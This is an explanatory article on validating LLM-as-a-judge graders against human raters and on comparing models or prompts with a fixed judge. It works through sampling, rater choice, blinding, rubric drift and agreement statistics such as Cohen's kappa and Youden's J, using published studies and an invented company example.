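# Validating LLM judges against human raters and comparing models or prompts with a fixed judge

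## What it means to validate a judge and what it means to compare systems

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares answers in place of a human rater. The answers usually come from other language models, but sometimes from people. LLM judges became common because many of the tasks people give language models have no answer key. A short program can mark a multiple-choice test, but it can't be used to assess whether a travel blog post about Hawaii is engaging. Human raters can assess this, but they are slow and have to be paid. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues paid theirs $20 for every 20 questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

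Researchers use judges in two kinds of study. A validation study tests the judge by measuring how closely its verdicts match human ratings of the same answers. A comparative study takes the judge as given and uses its verdicts to rank two or more models or prompts. The two are easy to confuse because researchers often run both in the same paper, one after the other. But a judge that does well in a validation study can still rank the wrong model first in a comparison.

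### The judge, the rubric and the system

A judge is a model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings. In a study, the same model with a different prompt counts as a different judge, because the new prompt can change the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders and counted how often it gave the same verdict each time. It did so in 65% of cases with their default prompt, and in 51% with a prompt that asked it to score both answers instead of picking a winner.

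A rubric is the written criteria that the judge and the human raters both apply. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the successor to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, defines a rubric more strictly as a grading framework, developed with subject experts, that sets out separate score levels and explicit criteria for each. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) used a rubric roughly like this in *Judge's Verdict*. Their raters gave 1 to an answer that fully addressed the question, 0.5 to one that covered part of it, and 0 to one that failed or conflicted with the facts. Many rubrics are looser. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and let it decide how to weigh them.

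In a comparison, a system is a model together with its prompt and settings, so two systems can share a model. In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the same tasks with and without access to what they had saved from earlier sessions. The model, prompt and grader stayed the same, so each comparison was between two systems that differed in a single setting. For the model GLM-5.1, the average score was 0.52 without access and 0.71 with it. A company choosing between two wordings of a customer-service prompt is also comparing two systems that differ in one respect.

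### Scoring one answer and choosing between two

In single-answer grading, which many papers call pointwise scoring, the judge reads one question and one answer and returns a score. The score is a number from 1 to 10 with the MT-Bench prompt, but other prompts use only pass or fail. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads one question and two answers and chooses the better answer or calls a tie.

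Either prompt can also include a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. On ten maths questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt, but in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had already worked out separately.

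The choice between pairwise comparison and single-answer grading often depends on how many judgments each requires. Ten systems make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225, whereas single-answer grading needs one pass per system. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that single grades may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

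The formats can also give different results on the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers almost identically, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale, neither statistically significant. When the prompt required a choice, the same models still picked winners, but on many questions the winner changed when the experimenters repeated the comparison.

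Pairwise comparison can also lead a judge to reward qualities that the rubric leaves out. The open-source judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) were told to assess only whether an answer did what the user asked, but in pairwise mode they still tended to favour assertive, long-winded or flattering answers. They were much steadier when they scored one answer at a time. So validating a judge in one format does not validate it in the other.

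### What varies and what stays fixed

*Judge's Verdict* is almost purely a validation study. Han and colleagues collected 1,994 answers, obtained three expert ratings for each, and had 54 models grade the same answers. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote some of the answers and also ranks seventh among the judges by correlation with the raters. That rank reflects only its grading, not the quality of its own answers, which Han and colleagues say plainly they were not measuring.

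A validation study compares the judge with a human reference, which is the set of human ratings, single or combined, that the researchers take as correct. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists several ways to measure the match: correlation with human scores, correlation between rankings of systems, agreement with pairwise preferences, and agreement with combined labels. A common statistic for agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance.

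A comparative study instead keeps the judge and rubric fixed and varies the systems, which all answer the same items. NAAIMES treats validating a judge and comparing systems as separate duties. Evaluators should validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. When they compare models, they should also keep the criteria, rubric and grader the same, since otherwise they may mistake differences in the judging for differences in the answers.

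| | Validation study | Comparative study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How far do the judge's verdicts match human ratings? | Which system does better by this judge's verdicts? |
| What varies | Who grades: one or more judges, set against human raters | The system: its model, prompt or settings |
| What stays fixed | The answers, the rubric and the human reference | The items, the rubric and the judge |
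| Unit of analysis | One answer, or one pair of answers, with a human rating and a judge's verdict | One item that every system has answered |
| Quantity estimated | Agreement with the human reference | Difference in average judge score or pass rate, or the judge's win rate |
| Human ratings needed? | Yes | No for a claim about judge scores; yes for a claim about what people would say |
| Sentence the author may write | "On answers like these, this judge agrees with our raters this often." | "On these items, under this rubric, B scores higher than A on this judge." |

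### Three claims

The bottom row of the table holds two claims, and most readers of a comparison want another one that is not there.

Saying that a judge agrees with human raters is a claim about the judge. A researcher needs human ratings to establish it but doesn't need to compare systems, so the rated answers could all come from one model. How widely the claim applies depends on which answers the raters saw.

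Anyone with enough questions and a computing budget can establish that system B scores higher than system A on a particular judge, to whatever precision they like and without human ratings. But the result applies only to that judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that a raw win rate estimates how often the judge prefers an answer, not how often people do. Adding questions makes the estimate of the judge's preference more precise but does not improve the estimate of human preference. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) similarly objects that rankings shift when the judge model changes and scores shift when the judge's prompt changes, so a public leaderboard may reflect its judge as much as the systems it ranks.

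"People would rate B higher than A" is usually what the reader wants to know. Agreement figures cannot establish it, because they contain no comparison of A with B. Judge scores cannot either, because they contain no people. An author who relies on a judge needs both kinds of evidence, and the human ratings have to bear on A and B in particular, since a judge may be more lenient towards one of them than towards the other. Fiedler reports a real case of this kind, in which two judges each put the less accurate of two models ahead on a set of biology questions. (Raters could also grade every answer from both systems, and then nobody would need the judge. The expense of doing so is the reason for having one.)

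### The MT-Bench pattern

The MT-Bench paper of 2023 ran a validation and a comparison one after the other, and many later papers have the same shape.

For the validation, six models answered the 80 questions, each of which had a follow-up. Fifty-eight raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged the pairs as well. On the opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two anonymous models, and found 87% agreement without ties and 64% with them. The paper's abstract reports over 80% agreement with human preferences, the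 same level as between humans, but that figure leaves out ties. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with an AI dental hygiene coach, still cites it as background.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's single-answer grades also matched the raters well, then used them to score ten models, averaging the grades across 160 answers for each. The scores ran from 2.61 for LLaMA-13B, a model with no chat training, to 8.99 for GPT-4 itself. Human raters would be very unlikely to reverse a gap that large. But three versions of Vicuna-7B, trained on different amounts of conversation from the same collection, scored 5.95, 6.00 and 6.04, and none was among the six models in the MT-Bench validation. Gaps this small call for caution because, in the validation, GPT-4's agreement with raters was nearly 100% when one model was far better than the other but only about 70% when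 the two were close.

Discussing those scores, Zheng and colleagues write that a small training set can quickly teach a model "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)". The scores support the claim about GPT-4's preferences, but the claim in parentheses is about human preferences and rests on the validation. The validation gave that claim more support than most later papers could offer, because it also included a check on whole models, in which GPT-4's win rates for the six models closely followed the raters' win rates.

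Later versions tend to include less human validation. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) studies how well models forecast events. Human raters graded the reasoning on 170 events without seeing the judge's scores, and their grades differed from the judge's by an average of 0.42 points on a five-point scale. The paper then uses the judge's scores to compare the models' reasoning.

*ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants anticipate what a user needs, checks its judge against 258 human ratings of 60 moments in conversations and then ranks 16 models. The models in second, third and fourth place had pass rates of 52.5%, 51.9% and 50.4%. Sixty moments are probably enough to reveal a very inaccurate judge, but they are rather few for testing whether the judge grades all 16 models equally well. The order of models with such close pass rates depends on that.

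*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common practice in which experts rate a convenience sample (whichever answers were easiest to get rated). If the judge agrees with the experts well enough, researchers use that agreement as their main reason for replacing human review. They then use the experts' ratings only to assess the judge, though the ratings could have gone directly into the estimate of how good the systems are.

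### An invented example

Suppose a company has one model and two prompts, A and B. The model answers the same 500 customer questions with each prompt. A judge reads each answer separately and passes or fails it under a fixed rubric. Suppose also that human raters have marked all 1,000 answers good or bad under the same rubric, and that the company accepts their marks as the human reference. In practice, a company would almost never have human marks for every answer.

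| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 500 | 500 |
| Answers the raters find good | 350 | 380 |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 315 | 342 |
| Answers the raters find bad | 150 | 120 |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 60 | 24 |

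## Collecting the human ratings used as the reference

On an ordinary budget, the company in this example might pay for 200 human ratings instead of 1,000. It would have to decide which answers to have rated, who should rate them and what instructions to give the raters. Most of these decisions are hard to change after the ratings are collected.

### Which answers to rate

The sample needs answers from every system the judge will later score. If raters marked only the answers written with prompt B, the company would find that the judge passes one bad answer in five (24 of 120), but it couldn't know that the judge passes two in five (60 of 150) with prompt A.

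A random draw from all 1,000 answers would probably include plenty from both prompts. With more systems, researchers often fix the number from each so that none has only a handful. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search agents, used a judge to decide whether two consecutive web searches were the same or different. Three of the authors labelled 104 pairs of searches, 13 from each of eight combinations of model, time period and setting. With 13 pairs per combination, a judge that errs on one pair in ten would make only about one mistake in each, too few to distinguish from chance.

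Some researchers also balance the sample by the judge's own scores, because a plain random sample may contain mostly easy cases. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) drew seven images from each combination of eight experimental conditions and three judge scores, 168 in all. This changed the mix of images, so the researchers weighted each one to restore the proportions of the full set. Without the weights, their estimate of the judge's bias in one condition was off by more than 0.38. After weighting, the judge scored 0.067 below the average human, and its bias did not differ detectably between conditions.

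The arithmetic is easier to follow in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), where an LLM checks whether a judge's reasons support its verdict. A human annotator reviewed 120 of these checks. The researchers deliberately included 78 rejections, which were rare in practice. The annotator agreed with all 42 approvals and 68 of the 78 rejections, or 91.7% overall. Approvals made up 622 of the 700 checks in the full study, and weighting agreement by that mix gives 98.6%.

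Raters should also label the final outcome the study reports. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) combines several LLM decisions into one label for each response. The researchers had raters check these final labels because the rule for combining the decisions could be wrong even if most of the decisions were right.

### Whose ratings to collect

How well a judge agrees with humans can depend heavily on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, each scored by three experts and five crowdworkers. A judge built on a Qwen model had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, depending on which quality of the summary was being scored, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

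Each crowdworker's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so they weren't clicking at random. But their scores varied with the article and hardly at all with which of the 16 systems had summarised it. The choice of system explained about 1% of the variation in the crowd's scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% in the experts'. The crowd's ratings were therefore almost useless for comparing the systems.

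Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated everything twice and could see each other's first scores before the second round, so the procedure may explain some of the gap. Larger judges came closer to the experts' ratings but no closer to the crowd's. This means the larger judges' standard is more like the experts', but it doesn't show that the experts' standard is better.

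The choice of raters should follow from the claim. The company needs raters who resemble its customers if it wants to say that customers prefer prompt B, and raters who know warranty law if it wants to say that prompt B gives fewer wrong answers about warranty law. Reporting that a judge "agrees with three experts" is more informative than reporting that it "agrees with humans". *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors*, for example, identifies its six raters as the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two frontier LLMs. It reports the judge's agreement with each group separately, as well as a pooled figure. The pooled figure partly measures agreement between LLMs, so it can't serve as a human reference.

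### What to hide from the raters

A rater who knows that an answer comes from a famous model, or that the judge has already failed it, may grade it differently. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, the four raters saw each image and the benchmark's reference explanation, but not the experimental condition or the judge's score. Removing a model's name takes almost no effort, though it can't hide a distinctive style.

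Hiding the judge's verdict from human raters matters most in a validation study, because the study is meant to compare two independent opinions. The annotator in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* could see the LLM's verdict, so the paper treats its agreement figure as an upper bound. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns of a "rubber-stamping trap" when people correct a machine's output instead of starting from their own.

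*MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, had paid online raters mark responses pass or fail on several criteria after seeing the judge's written evidence. The judge agreed with the raters on 82.6% of judgments, compared with 79.3% agreement among the raters themselves. The paper calls the judge statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator, which may be true, but every rater had started from the judge's account of the conversation, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed with the judge without it.

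Raters can influence each other too. Narayanan notes that agreement among the SummEval experts was 0.41 in the first round (1 is perfect agreement) and 0.71 after they had seen each other's scores. The rise may come partly from experts correcting mistakes and partly from their deferring to colleagues. Keeping the first-round scores at least lets later readers see how large the change was.

### Settling the rubric before the validation

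People often change their minds about what a good answer is while they are grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use the EvalGen tool to build automatic checks for a model that picked out named entities, such as brands, from tweets. As they marked outputs good or bad, the tool generated candidate checks and searched for the ones that best matched the practitioners' marks.

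Two participants started with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After grading some outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Other participants added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not anticipated. One began to wonder how to treat hashtags only after seeing that some outputs kept the hash sign and others dropped it. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Another participant gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

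This is a problem for validation because raters may apply different rules to the tenth answer and the ninetieth, while the judge applies one rubric throughout. Some apparent judge errors then reflect changes in the raters' standards. Adjusting the judge's prompt after each disagreement makes the problem worse, because the judge will then agree with the raters more on those answers than on new ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises researchers to tune the judge on data separate from the human-labelled sample. It compares even informal tweaks on the labelled answers to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

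The company could set aside 100 of its 500 questions for development. Raters would grade both prompts' answers to those questions, discuss the hard ones and rewrite the rubric, while the engineers adjusted the judge. Once the rubric and judge were final, the raters would use that rubric to grade a sample of answers to the other 400 questions. The split is by question because two answers to the same question may be nearly identical, and the judge should not be tuned on one and tested on the other.

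Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle. They compare grading to a court of law, where new cases keep turning up issues that the existing rules don't cover. If they are right, any frozen rubric will eventually be a poor fit for some answer. Freezing it is still worthwhile because it keeps the raters and the judge on the same standard. But if the company later adds a model that fails in unfamiliar ways, it may need to revise the rubric, freeze it again and collect new ratings.

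### When more than one label fits

Even with a settled rubric, a rater may think two labels are both correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between raters because one person can find a comment toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another.

Most studies use forced choice, in which the rater must pick a single label. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater ticks every label that could reasonably apply. Suppose 100 raters read two comments, and those who find both labels reasonable split evenly when they have to choose:

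| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who find only "toxic" reasonable | 65 | 50 |
| Raters who find only "not toxic" reasonable | 35 | 20 |
| Raters who find both reasonable | 0 | 30 |
| "Toxic" votes under forced choice | 65 | 65 |
| "Toxic" ticks in response sets | 65 | 80 |

A moderator who wants to hide anything that three-quarters of people could reasonably call toxic should hide only the second comment. But both comments have the same forced-choice votes, and recruiting more raters would not help tell them apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the same forced-choice votes are compatible with infinitely many patterns of response sets unless the task tells raters what to do when two labels fit.

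A judge may resolve these cases differently from people. A rater and a judge might both consider a comment borderline, but the rater settles on "not toxic" and the judge on "toxic". The validation study then records a disagreement, although both had the same view of the comment. Guerdan and colleagues asked LLMs to rate the same items in both formats and found large differences between the models. For the fluency of summaries, the probability that a model that chose the negative label would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

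Their most striking example uses a set of online comments rated for toxicity. Under forced choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first of eight judges and Mistral Small came seventh. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. (In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues put the largest loss from choosing a judge by forced-choice ratings at 31%.)

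The original raters had given only forced-choice labels, so the human response sets in this example came from a model. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions, based on the LLMs' behaviour, about how many raters would have accepted a second label. The example shows that the usual procedure can rank a very good judge near the bottom under plausible assumptions, but it is still unknown how often this happens with real raters. With the best forced-choice measure, the loss stayed small until 20% to 30% of the raters who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.

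The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels fit. If that isn't possible, raters can give response sets, which take more effort. Researchers who already have forced-choice ratings can collect both formats for a small subset and use it to estimate how raters resolve unclear cases. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, collecting both formats for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

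Clearer labels also help. Raters in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) agreed well on whether a model had solved a riddle but much less on which of 13 types of error it had made. The paper attributes this mostly to its guideline, which left raters to decide the boundary between "hallucinated" and "right category, wrong entity". It ended up using the error types only for description.

### Having several people rate the same answer

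If only one person rates each answer, there is no way to tell how much raters disagree, and they often disagree a lot. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six volunteers had scored each message from 0 to 4 on how well it described the change. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages, and on nearly half, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

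Researchers usually combine such scores into a median, an average or a majority vote, and treat the result as the correct answer. A median of 2 can mean that all six raters gave a 2, or that they gave 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. A judge's score of 3 differs from every rater's score in the first case but matches one rater's in the second. The individual scores are worth keeping and publishing because nobody can recover them from the median. Researchers can also use them to test a human in the same way as the judge, by comparing one rater with the median of the others. He and colleagues say this needs at least four raters per item to work well.

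Each extra rating of the same answer leaves less money for rating new ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best way to split the budget depends on the purpose, and cites work in which, for some comparisons of two options, a large enough budget is better spent on new items. Many teams compromise by having only some answers rated more than once. In *MSI-Bench*, 340 of the 458 labelled pass-or-fail criteria had at least two independent labels.

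Researchers often use agreement between human raters as the standard that a judge has to meet, but this agreement is hard to estimate when the overlap is sparse, meaning very few answers have more than one rater. Sparse overlap is likely where experts are scarce, and *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) describes human-labelled data as severely limited in many real-world domains. Suppose two raters have 10 of 200 answers in common and agree on 8. Their long-run agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, which is too wide to tell whether a judge with 75% agreement does better or worse than a person. If they shared 50 answers and agreed on 40, the range would narrow to about 67% to 89%.

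SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written digest of a September 2026 paper with the same title, reports how often validation studies go wrong when raters label few of the same items. When pairs of raters have only 5% of labels in common, a study can lead to the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time. It can also pick the wrong judge as the best of ten candidates 65% of the time, compared with 90% for a random choice. The digest recommends an overlap of about 25% for judges that are not borderline cases. Concentrating the shared items in the most informative parts of the data, instead of choosing them at random, can halve the number of false rejections. The digest omits details of the study design, including how many raters and items there were and what counted as a wrong decision, so its figures are more useful as a warning about low overlap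 than as a target for another study.

A team could choose its shared items from the cases where two LLM judges disagree. In *CulturalRiddles*, human raters disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of such cases, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed. If the team oversampled these cases, it would again have to weight the results before quoting an overall figure.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the judge's ratings or the omitted rater's are closer to those of the remaining raters. This requires people who have rated the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts this test to data without shared annotators, but each item still needs several labels, and its basic simulations use three.

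If raters agree only weakly on the shared items, collecting more labels may not make the judge usable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* recommends combining human and LLM ratings only where people would substantially agree with each other. Otherwise, it advises grading everything by hand or using a trusted automatic measure.

### When the raters are mistaken

Whether raters can be mistaken depends on the question. If the company asks which answer people like better, it is measuring the raters' own preferences, and the main risk is that it has asked the wrong people. If it asks whether an answer is correct, the raters may be wrong, and several may make the same mistake.

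Suppose raters mark answers right or wrong and are correct 90% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with them 90% of the time. A judge that was also correct 90% of the time, but whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would agree with them 82% of the time. A judge that copied all their mistakes would agree with them 100% of the time, so it would rank first in a validation study, ahead of the perfect judge. Its agreement would be good evidence that it predicts these raters' marks but poor evidence that it recognises correct answers.

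Researchers can check raters by giving them some items with known answers. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), the two authors independently scored 102 pairs of entities, 50 that matched and 52 that did not, then compared their labels with each other and with the known answers. This is a much stronger test than an attention check like the one in *MSI-Bench*, which can only catch people who aren't reading. It helps less with open-ended answers, where a rater may do well on the items that have an answer key and still judge the others badly.

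Many studies have no known correct answers. The alternative annotator test assumes this, because experts are expensive and often unavailable, and uses the raters' collective labels instead. A judge that passes is a reasonable substitute for another rater from the same group, with any mistakes the group shares.

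## Measuring agreement between judge and raters

With the ratings collected, the next step is to work out how closely the judge matches them. Researchers use several coefficients for this, and the same judge can look strong on one and mediocre on another. The invented company's 1,000 answers, with both prompts pooled, give these counts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters find good | 657 | 73 | 730 |
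| Raters find bad | 84 | 186 | 270 |
| Total | 741 | 259 | 1,000 |

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement, which papers also call accuracy or exact match, is the share of answers on which the judge and the raters reach the same verdict. Here it is (657 + 186) / 1,000, or 84.3%. It doesn't account for agreement that a judge could reach without assessing the answers. The raters find 73% of the answers good, so a judge that passed every answer would agree with them 73% of the time.

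Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the raters would agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The judge passes 74.1% of answers and the raters pass 73%, so by chance both would pass 54.1% of answers (0.741 × 0.730) and both would fail 7.0% (0.259 × 0.270), for a total of 61.1%. Observed agreement is 84.3%, so kappa is (0.843 − 0.611) / (1 − 0.611), or about 0.60. A judge that passed every answer would have a kappa of 0.

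Han and colleagues interpret kappa using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These ranges stay the same however hard people find the task.

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. If the company's judge kept the same error rates but graded a sample in which 95% of the answers were good, its percent agreement would rise to 88.9% and its kappa would fall to 0.34. The judge would be no better or worse, so comparing kappas from data sets with very different mixes is risky.

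### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 657 / 730, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 186 / 270, or 0.69. Neither changes just because the sample contains more good answers. The specificity also shows that this judge passes almost a third of the bad answers, which can't be seen from the 84.3% agreement alone.

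Youden's J combines the two:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The company's judge has a J of about 0.59. A single number is convenient for ranking judges, but it doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.90 would have the same J but grade much more harshly.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is the right measure for choosing a judge that will later compare models. If a share x of a model's answers is good, the judge passes

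sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

of them. Subtract this expression for one model from the same expression for another, and the measured gap turns out to be J times the true gap. A judge with a J of 0.59 shrinks a true gap of 10 points to about 6. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because its scale is more familiar. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order. The company's judge scores 0.79.

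They illustrate the argument with two judges that checked 1,000 answers for safety violations, 8.3% of which were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable answers. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B had the higher percent agreement, 90% against 85%, because acceptable answers were much more common than violations. B's kappa, calculated from the counts, is also higher, at 0.42 against 0.38. But A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49.

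This is a good reason not to pick a judge on percent agreement, but it doesn't show whether A or B is the better choice. A preserves more of the gap between two models, but its extra false alarms also make the measured rates noisier. For two models with violation rates near 8.3% and equal numbers of answers, the ratio of measured gap to sampling noise differs by at most 1% between the judges, so a company with few test questions would gain almost nothing from A's higher J.

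Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Balanced accuracy led to the choice of the judge that best ranked five models in 75% of the simulations, compared with 68% for percent agreement and 62% for F1, a common measure that ignores correctly rejected answers. The simulated judges had random error rates, so many were useless, and the advantage could be smaller on a realistic shortlist of decent judges.

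Their argument against kappa assumes that the reference labels are true. If they are, correcting for chance is irrelevant and J is easier to interpret. When the reference labels are the opinions of fallible raters, kappa has an advantage because it treats both sets of labels the same way, so a researcher can compute it between two people as easily as between a person and a judge.

The rule that J scales the gap also requires the judge to have the same error rates on both systems. Prompts A and B don't meet this condition, because the judge's specificity is 0.60 on one and 0.80 on the other, which average to the pooled value of 0.69.

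### Correlation and weighted kappa

When the judge gives scores instead of pass or fail, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's correlation is

r = covariance of the two sets of scores / (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

and is 1 when the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the raters'. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it needs only the order to match. Both ignore whether the scores are the same.

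Suppose raters give 25 answers a 1, 25 a 2, 25 a 3 and 25 a 4, and the judge always scores one point higher. The correlation is 1, although the judge never gives the same score as the raters. Plain kappa understates the agreement. It is −0.23, below the 0 expected from random scoring, because it treats a miss by one point as no better than a miss by three.

Weighted kappa falls between the two. It gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

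weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

Plain kappa is the special case of weighted kappa in which every disagreement gets the same penalty. With linear weights, the penalty is the number of points between the two scores, and with quadratic weights it is the square of that number. The generous judge gets 0.33 with linear weights and 0.71 with quadratic weights, so a paper that reports a weighted kappa without naming the weights leaves out important information.

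How much the extra point matters depends on the claim. The company would be wrong to announce that its average answer scores 4 out of 5. If it only wanted to compare two prompts, a constant extra point would cancel out, except for answers already at the top of the scale, which couldn't receive it.

### The grading scale

The scoring scale in the prompt can also change how well the judge agrees with human raters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls when one party scores consistently higher than the other. The average human score and the average LLM score agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale.

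Both people and models could use fractions on every scale, so having fewer choices does not explain why the 0–5 scale did best. The range itself seems to change how raters place their scores. If a model judged each answer the same way on every scale and only stretched its score to fit the range, its rescaled scores would match almost perfectly. They came close to this on more objective tasks, such as rating how similar two sentences are, but much less so on MT-Bench and the SummEval summaries.

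The 150 items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, and the best scale differed between benchmarks. The results are enough to make 0–5 a sensible default but not to recommend it for every task. They also show that a judge validated on one scale needs validating again if the scale changes.

### Large gaps between coefficients

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how much the coefficients differ. They ran 21 models as judges, the newest released in March 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments on three public benchmarks. These were MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with human verdicts), JudgeBench (350 pairs labelled for objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer).

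On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its exact match. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact match of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it on MT-Bench. They put chance agreement at about one third, since there are three possible verdicts. At that level, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Ties are a more likely cause, because their exact match leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement fell from 85% to 66% once ties were included. This fits the explanation, since 66% agreement would give a kappa of about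 0.49.

The low kappas on MT-Bench therefore mostly reflect disagreement about which pairs are ties. This is still a failure to match the raters, and the headline figure of 85% doesn't show it. But switching to kappa won't necessarily lower the figure by 40 points on other data sets.

The judges' rankings also changed from one benchmark to another. The largest shift is 14 places according to the paper's abstract, but its full table of ranks shows Llama 3.3 70B dropping 15, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. These shifts are partly due to how close the judges are on MT-Bench, where all 21 kappas fall between 0.38 and 0.51 and a small difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, the kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88.

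The benchmarks also test different abilities. Llama's kappa fell from 0.47 on MT-Bench, where the labels record what people preferred, to 0.28 on JudgeBench, where they record which answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.49 to 0.88. A judge can be good at predicting which answer people will like and bad at noticing which one is wrong. (Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, which may have lowered some scores on the harder benchmark.)

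Some researchers run a judge several times and report how often it repeats its verdicts. This repeatability is no substitute for a comparison with human ratings, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992 out of 1, but also the worst position bias. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked each position half the time, but Qwen picked one position in about 69% of its verdicts. On JudgeBench, it changed its choice on 37% of pairs when the order changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same combination to a lesser degree.

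### Comparing the judge with another human

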